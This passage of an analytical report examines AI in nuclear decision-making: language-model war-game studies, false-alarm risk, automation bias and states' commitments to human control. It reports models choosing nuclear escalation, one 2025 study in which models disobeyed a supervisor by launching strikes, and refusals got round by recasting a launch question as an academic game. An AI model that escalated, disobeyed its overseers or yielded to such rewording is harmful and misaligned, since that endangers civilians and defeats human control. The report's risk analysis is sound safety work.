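| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% of games | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. All-out war happened three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice through accidents, after choosing a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other. No model chose any of the eight concessions on offer, even when losing. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent reduced its level of violence only 25% of the time.

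Deadlines appeared to have a large effect. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. The deadline games also had different storylines, so Payne could not fully separate the two effects. Even so, nuclear crises always involve deadlines, so a model that seems cautious in a test without one may behave differently in a real crisis.

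Some of the violence was due to the game's rules. The side that escalated further gained territory, and a side with enough territory won outright. Some prompts also told the model that its opportunity might not come again. A model could therefore choose a nuclear strike because it was a good move in the game.

Jensen and colleagues got very different results by asking for advice on a single decision. They wrote 76 crisis scenarios and gave eight models five choices: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. Every model chose nuclear use in under 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose it. The models chose nuclear threats in 8% to 22% of answers.

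Both studies included GPT-5.2, so the difference between the results cannot be due only to the choice of models. Part of it comes from the number of choices in Payne's games, which lasted about 16 turns on average, with two players choosing in each turn. If each player had a 2% chance of using a nuclear weapon in each turn, at least one would do so in about 48% of games (1 − 0.98³²). Payne's figure is still twice as high, and his rules and the back-and-forth between opponents probably account for much of the remaining gap.

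Jensen and colleagues also asked each question five times, with the choices in a different order each time. Models gave the same answer all five times for only 43% of the crisis prompts, and gave both nuclear and non-nuclear answers for 24%. A president's staff could therefore receive opposite advice by asking the same question twice. Consistency alone doesn't make a model's advice safe, because the most consistent model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, also chose nuclear use most often.

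The answers depended on which country the model was advising. On average, the models chose a nuclear threat or strike in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. The difference may reflect national policies rather than bias, since some states threaten early nuclear use and the models often referred to national policies in their reasoning.

In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Jensen and colleagues, 2026), nine models advised a fictional state that had the only nuclear weapons and faced no retaliation. Some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. Several refused to answer a direct question about launching, but all nine answered when the same decision was presented as a move in an academic game. Refusal is therefore a weak safeguard if rewording the question can get round it.

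Worries about AI advice go back to a 2024 experiment by Rivera and co-authors, in which five AI models ran eight countries in a two-week simulation. All five escalated, and their moves were unpredictable. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 study of 12 later models, in which models disobeyed a supervisor's orders by launching nuclear strikes.

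Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, think the alarm about models escalating conflicts is premature. They reran part of the 2024 experiment on a small model with little safety training. Reducing the randomness of its answers to almost zero lowered its average escalation score by 48%. A short instruction to think about de-escalation lowered the score by 57% and eliminated nuclear strikes. These results are good evidence that escalation is not a fixed property of a model. But they did not measure whether the simulated countries achieved their other aims. A user could presumably also make a model more aggressive with a short instruction.

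Neither Payne nor Jensen et al. had people play the same scenarios. In the war game by Schneider et al., 9% of human teams used nuclear weapons in the more dangerous scenario, but they had no live opponent. Payne and Jensen et al. both cite a 2024 war game about a conflict between the United States and China in which language models could be more aggressive than national-security experts, but that game had no nuclear options.

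These simulations show what a model chooses, but they leave out the leader who receives its advice. A president might ignore the advice, or follow it only when it matched his own view. To measure its influence, researchers would need to give human players advice from different models and see how their decisions changed. The models tested will also soon be out of date. The tests are most useful as evidence that a model's advice can change with the wording, the deadline or the rules, and that one reassuring test is not enough to rely on.

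### How AI could make a mistaken launch less likely

Schwartz and Horowitz set out the optimistic case in *Out of the Loop Again* (2025). Better software could reduce false alarms and also miss fewer real attacks. Better detection could itself make war less likely, because a first strike is more tempting if the victim might not see it coming. Several of the experts Shaw and colleagues interviewed also saw greater confidence in warning as an opportunity.

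People make serious mistakes without AI, sometimes by rejecting a machine's correct output. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it. Researchers use the term "algorithm aversion" for the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is more reliable than human judgement. This tendency could be just as dangerous in a nuclear crisis, if frightened officers refused to believe software that had correctly identified a false alarm.

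Software could also give operators more time. In Barrett and colleagues' model, operators who have only three minutes fail to explain an alarm 42% of the time. Software that halved the average time they need would reduce this to 18%, and giving them four more minutes would reduce it to 14%.

Commanders might not use the extra time to think. In the war against Iran, the American military used Maven's speed to attack thousands of targets in a short period. A nuclear state could likewise use faster warning to launch earlier.

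A better detector can also make people less careful. The number of false attack reports that reach a leader depends on both:

false reports reaching a leader = false alarms × chance that officers fail to catch one

| Invented example | False alarms | Chance that officers miss one | False reports reaching a leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1 a year | 1% | 1 in 100 years |
| AI, officers equally careful | 1 in 10 years | 1% | 1 in 1,000 years |
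| AI, officers much less careful | 1 in 10 years | 20% | 1 in 50 years |

In the last row, the software removes nine-tenths of the false alarms, but people fail to recognise twice as many as before. AI reduces the danger only if it cuts the number of false alarms by a larger factor than it raises the chance that a duty officer fails to recognise one as false. Studies of automation bias suggest that this chance may rise, but nobody has measured by how much among nuclear duty officers.

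A state could secure the benefits of AI more easily if it used AI to cast doubt on alarms but not to confirm them. A program could search for clouds, debris, research rockets and faulty equipment that might explain a signal, while officers still required independent evidence before reporting an attack. However, an enemy could trick the program into classifying a real attack as a false alarm, which would matter most to a state whose forces could not survive a first strike.

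### Whether human disobedience is a safeguard

People often defend human control by citing officers who disobeyed orders and so prevented disaster. The best evidence for this comes from the mid-1970s, when all but one of about thirty Soviet missile command centres ignored a false alert order.

But the case also shows why disobedience is a poor last safeguard. If the order had been to launch, one obedient centre could have started a war. If each of thirty centres independently had a 29 in 30 chance of refusing a false launch order, the chance that all would refuse would be only 36% ((29/30)³⁰). Crews would probably be more reluctant to launch missiles than to go on alert, but they would also be more afraid that the order was real.

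Disobedience is useful only if officers are more likely to refuse a false order than a genuine one. An officer who refused half of all orders at random would prevent half of the authorised launches along with half of the mistaken ones. The historical cases cannot show how well officers tell false orders from genuine ones, because refusals that avert a disaster become famous, while cases in which an officer obeys a false order that someone then cancels are easily forgotten.

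A launch crew receives its orders without evidence of an attack, so if AI has misled the president, the crew has no radar data with which to question the orders.

An officer in a warning centre is in a better position, because he sees the evidence and a single report from him can stop an alarm before it reaches the leaders. Rejecting an alarm is more an act of judgement than of disobedience, since assessing alarms is his job. His judgement also depends on how the software presents the evidence. If a program had combined everything Petrov saw in 1983 into a single figure of 97% confidence, he could still have rejected the alarm, but without seeing his best reasons for doing so.

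## State commitments to human control of nuclear launch

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said publicly that people will, or should, control the use of nuclear weapons. Some of their statements apply only to the decision to launch, while others also apply to the warnings and advice a leader receives beforehand, where software could mislead the leader.

### What each state has promised

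The table gives the key words of each statement, as they appear in the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. The Russian quotation is an unofficial translation.

| Who and when | Key words | What a government could still do |
|---|---|---|
| United States, United Kingdom and France, August 2022 | "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Decide for itself which actions are critical, and count a quick approval as involvement |
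| Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, November 2024 | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Let software judge whether an attack is real, draft the options and send out the order |
| US Congress, section 1638 of the defence act for 2025 | AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" | Let software do all the informing |
| China, white paper of November 2025 | "human beings take the ultimate responsibility" and weapons stay "under human control" | Automate many steps and hold a person responsible for the result |
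| India, February 2026 | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" | Let software do all the informing |
| United States, May 2026 | "in all cases", a human in the loop "for informing and executing the President's decisions" | Have one person check the information at one point |
| Russia, May 2026 | "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role" | Give machines any role short of the decisive one |
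| Pakistan, in a comment to the UN | Supports "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions" | Decide for itself what is meaningful |

In the imagined alert described earlier, software interpreted all the evidence before the president chose a response. This is consistent with the Biden-Xi statement because a human made the decision. It is harder to reconcile with the 2022 paper, which also requires human control over the steps that inform the decision. But a duty officer reviewed the alarm, so a government could say that a human was involved.

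The Biden-Xi wording may not exclude automated launch. In Lowther and McGiffin's proposal for an American "dead hand", the president chooses responses in advance and switches the system to automatic in a crisis. A government could claim that the president had controlled "the decision" by making it early. Section 1638 leaves less room for this claim because it also calls for human action in carrying out the president's decision, which a system that fired without a crew would lack.

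American wording has also changed. The Biden administration's 2022 review of nuclear policy promised a human in the loop for "all actions critical to" informing and executing the president's decisions. The 2026 report omits that phrase and adds "in all cases". One person somewhere in the warning chain might satisfy the newer version. However, the Arms Control Association treats it as a reaffirmation, and the change may mean nothing.

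China's white paper gives the purpose of human control as preventing "unauthorized actions", which leaves out mistaken launches made on an authorised order. In October 2026 India's delegate told the UN that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans", according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). This wording covers only the use of the weapons, while India's February statement could also cover decisions to move them or put them on alert.

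In its comment, Pakistan urges all nuclear-weapon states to endorse human control but does not explicitly say that it has bound itself to do so. However, Pakistan, the United States, the United Kingdom and France all endorsed the final document of a 2024 summit on military AI in South Korea. That document repeats the broad wording of the 2022 paper.

Most of these statements do not specify which human must be in control. They leave in place the danger that a submarine captain with authority delegated in advance will launch, or that a president will launch on a false warning, because in both cases a human makes the decision.

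Israel and North Korea do not appear in the Arms Control Association's list. Israel neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons (The Times of Israel, *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of weapons*), so it could hardly promise how it would launch them. North Korea is more worrying because its 2022 law on nuclear forces provides for an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an attack endangers its command system. It is unclear whether a machine or officers with standing orders would launch that strike.

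### Russia's objection to "meaningful human control"

In a comment to the UN in December 2024, Russia called human control over weapons that use AI "an important constraint" and said that the human decision-maker bears responsibility for the use of force. But it opposed putting the phrase "meaningful human control" into international agreements. It also opposed "context-appropriate human control and judgement" and requirements that systems be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. It objected that international law does not clearly define these terms.

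Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) found in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), that each country has its own understanding of human control. Some may mean a human "in the loop", who has to approve an action before it happens, while others may mean a human "on the loop", who can stop an action that otherwise goes ahead. Governments also disagree about what nuclear command, control and communications includes. In China the term refers mainly to software for command and control, while the American definition covers everything from situational awareness to the management of forces.

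Unclear wording is a reason to define the terms, though, and Russia's own phrase, "a decisive role", is no clearer. Vladislav Chernavskikh of SIPRI suggests in IPS's *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Decision-Making* (2026) that nuclear-armed states formally recognise the principle of human control and work out what it consists of. A joint text would probably have to avoid the word "meaningful", which Pakistan uses and Russia rejects.

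### The United Nations and the 2026 treaty conference

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to adopt resolution 80/23, which demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. The United States, the United Kingdom, France, Russia, Israel and North Korea voted against it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2026), from RSIS, a Singapore school of international studies, reports that every nuclear weapon state opposed the resolution or abstained.

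The United States, the United Kingdom and France therefore voted against a demand that resembles their own promise of 2022. The resolution goes further in some ways, since it covers whole systems instead of "critical" actions and urges nuclear states to publish policies for putting human control into practice. Its opening lines call the elimination of nuclear weapons the only absolute guarantee against their use, which a government that relies on deterrence might not want to endorse. Pravda.Ru's *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI*, which is not a strong source, reports that nuclear-armed states complained of vague language that could restrict military development. The votes are poor evidence that any of these governments wants automated launch, but they suggest that the nuclear powers don't want other countries to define human control for them.

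Most countries have agreed under the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to acquire nuclear weapons. The treaty's 2026 review conference ended in May without an agreed document, as the previous two had, so it produced no joint commitment on human control. The United States and Russia made their May 2026 promises in reports that each government submitted separately.

Efforts outside the UN have not filled the gap. A 2023 draft of an American declaration on military AI included the broad promise on nuclear weapons, but the current version leaves it out, according to Kimball's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). In December 2026 the 75 parties to a treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the meeting, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of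 AI use, urges nuclear nations to ensure* (2026).

### Talks between Washington, Beijing and Moscow

The United States told a UN committee in October 2026 that the UN was the wrong place to discuss military "superintelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI (PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire*). It has been more willing to discuss AI directly with China, and the two governments announced an AI dialogue in September 2026. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes the dialogue's aim as better communication on AI-related risks, which could include nuclear launch but does not require it.

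Donald Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards in a television interview that they had agreed AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". The Chinese state news agency reported that Xi had called for the two countries to keep AI under human control. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes both accounts, and neither quotation mentions nuclear weapons. A nuclear launch is a major military action, but a television interview is a weaker basis for a commitment than the 2024 statement, which both governments included in their official accounts of that year's meeting.

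Vladimir Putin joined Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, where the three leaders agreed to pursue a dialogue on nuclear risks, EconoTimes reported in *Trump, Putin and Xi Commit to Nuclear-Risk Dialogue in Shenzhen* (2026). The dialogue could lead to an agreement on human control of nuclear decisions, which Pravda.Ru said the three countries were seeking.

### Why compliance is hard to verify

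Satellite images can show how many missile silos a state has, but not whether a launch requires a person's approval. *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (Saltini and Pan, 2024) concludes that even if every nuclear state promised to keep launches under human control, there would be no simple way to verify those promises. As with an automated threat, a government could change the system after inspectors left. It would also have good reason to keep inspectors out, because an enemy who learned which officers had to approve a launch would know whom to kill or cut off.

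Even if inspectors found a person at the console, they would have to judge whether that person was in control. Ford (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry*, cites a report that an operator using the American Maven system could approve as many as 80 targets in an hour, compared with 30 without it. That is 45 seconds per target instead of two minutes. Ford, a former senior State Department official, says he cannot tell from outside whether such operators are checking the software's output or merely approving it. A foreign inspector would have the same difficulty.

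A government that wanted to use automated launch as a threat would have to reveal that it had broken its commitment to human control, but a secret system meant only for retaliation would be much harder to discover.

### Why a state might break its promise in war

Ford suggests that a state might hand over control to an automated system once an all-out nuclear war has begun. Each side may then try to destroy the other's remaining weapons before they can be fired, a strategy called damage limitation. At that point speed matters most, and there is little left to negotiate. Ford compares such automation to a warship's close-range gun, which the crew can set to fire automatically at incoming missiles. An automatic nuclear campaign would violate the Biden-Xi statement, but he doubts that leaders would care much "if the world were already burning".

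The argument is plausible as an account of how leaders might behave, but it has two weaknesses as a case for building such a system. First, someone still has to judge correctly that an all-out war has begun, and a false alarm could convince leaders that it has. Second, a limited nuclear war might still be stoppable, and an automatic campaign would make it harder to stop. The American promise also applies to this second danger, because it covers decisions to "terminate" nuclear use as well as to initiate it.

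States with very short warning times may be tempted much earlier. Su and colleagues cite an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister, who said Pakistan had 30 to 45 seconds during the May 2025 fighting to judge whether an incoming BrahMos missile carried a nuclear warhead. They see this as a significant incentive for Pakistan to use more AI. Faster assessment would leave a person little time to question the result, even if launch were not automated.

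### Whether the promise matters

Ford calls the Biden-Xi statement "low-hanging fruit" because he thinks national leaders are very unlikely to give a machine the power to start a nuclear war. A promise not to do so is therefore easy to make and changes little.

He worries more about AI in conventional war between nuclear states. A program that chooses targets to win the conventional fight might pick a command post that also controls nuclear forces. The state under attack could then fear it would soon lose its ability to retaliate. In May 2025, for example, India struck an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. A promise about who decides on nuclear use does not restrict such attacks, even though they could create a crisis that forces that decision.

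Ford is right that the narrow promise is easy, but a clear promise still gives officials a reason to reject proposals for automated launch systems. The Soviet Union built the partly automated Perimeter system, and Lowther and McGiffin have publicly argued for an automatic American one. The broad promise of 2022 is more demanding, because a government that took it seriously would have to keep people in control of the warning and advice that reach its leaders.

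Saltini and Pan make a different criticism, that a promise to keep a human in the loop can create a false sense of security, because a state can keep the promise and still have a high risk of launching by mistake. Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, calls the principle necessary but insufficient. His view is more reasonable, because a rule that excludes one route to nuclear war can be worth having even if it leaves others open.

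### A shared limit on risk

Saltini and Pan want states to agree on a maximum probability of an unintended launch, for instance one in ten million a year, and leave each state to decide how to stay below it. They take the idea from the regulation of nuclear power. In 1986 the American regulator set a limit of one large release of radioactive material per million years of reactor operation, which different reactor designs can meet in different ways.

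To check a command system against the limit, analysts would draw an event tree, which starts with a failure and follows each way that safeguards might stop it or fail to. Suppose that an AI program invents evidence of an attack once a year. The backup systems miss the error one time in 100, officers miss it one time in 100, and leaders then launch one time in ten. The yearly risk of a mistaken launch is:

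1 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.00001, or one in 100,000

That is 100 times the proposed limit. If the officers rely on the same software as the backup systems and miss every error that the backups miss, the risk rises to one in 1,000.

These numbers are invented, and finding real ones is the main difficulty. Nobody could confirm from experience that the risk was below the limit, since doing so with 95% confidence would take about 30 million years without a launch. The lowest figure in Barrett and colleagues' range for mistaken launches, 0.02% a year, is 2,000 times the limit. Saltini and Pan accept that states may be unable to measure the risk with confidence, but think that trying would at least show how weak simpler promises are.

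They also suggest a more practical goal, which is that AI should not increase the risk of nuclear use. Analysts could compare the same command system with and without an AI program, which is easier than estimating the total risk. Governments could share the method but keep their results secret, since they would not want rivals to see how their safeguards could fail.

### Evidence checked without AI

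A state could make the independent check suggested earlier mandatory, so that officers must confirm an attack using at least one source whose data no AI has processed. In the example, if this cut officers' chance of missing an error from one in 100 to one in 1,000, the total risk would fall to one in a million.

The main burden would fall on officers, who would have to keep practising skills they seldom needed. The check would also use some of the time before a decision. A state could adopt the rule on its own without revealing anything about its sensors. Rivals could not verify that it was following the rule, but the state would still benefit because it would be less likely to launch by mistake.

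### Testing the software and its operators

The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* proposes a common set of tests for AI in the American nuclear system. Testers would measure how often a program presents false information as fact, attack it with known methods, and watch how operators use it when tired, distracted or under pressure. The last test matters most for human control because it would measure automation bias in the operators themselves.

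Testing would cost little compared with modernising American nuclear forces, which the memo puts at $1.7 trillion or more over 30 years. The results would have to stay secret because they would show an enemy how to deceive the system, so testing would do little to reassure rivals, even though it would improve safety. But it could give officials grounds to reject a program that performs badly even in a simulation.

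### Limits on what AI may feed

Kimball wants AI used in early warning to stay physically disconnected from launch authority. He would also ban AI from choosing targets, whether for war plans made in peacetime or for new strikes during a war. Pravda.Ru describes similar proposals, including "data diodes", devices that let data pass in only one direction, with a human operator required at the connection.

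Physical separation is cheap compared with new missiles or submarines. It would prevent a software fault from launching a missile directly, but the software could still mislead a president.

The ban on choosing targets is more controversial. Ford believes an American president has a limited set of prepared options and almost no time to ask for new ones. AI could help a president spare certain targets or estimate how many civilians a strike would kill. This would be a benefit in a real attack, but in a false alarm, better options could make it easier to launch by mistake. One compromise would be to use AI to prepare options in peacetime, when experts have months to check them, and ban it from creating new ones within minutes.

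Kimball also proposes that states report regularly on their use of AI to a standing group of government experts. States could describe their general rules without revealing software or sensors. The group could not verify the reports, but it could press governments to explain what they mean by human control.

### A minimum time to decide

A state could guarantee its leader a minimum time to decide, for example ten minutes between the end of the briefing and any launch order. For land-based missiles, that would leave 18 minutes for detection, assessment and the briefing if an attack takes 30 minutes to arrive. If the attack takes 15 minutes, only three would remain, so the guarantee would in practice prevent launch on warning.

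The drawbacks resemble those of Phillips's rule against launching before a nuclear explosion. The state could lose its silo-based missiles, and a rival could not check that a president would wait. Announcing a fixed time would also tell an attacker how quickly it had to strike. For India and Pakistan, whose missiles can arrive within minutes, any useful minimum time would mean waiting until after the first impact.
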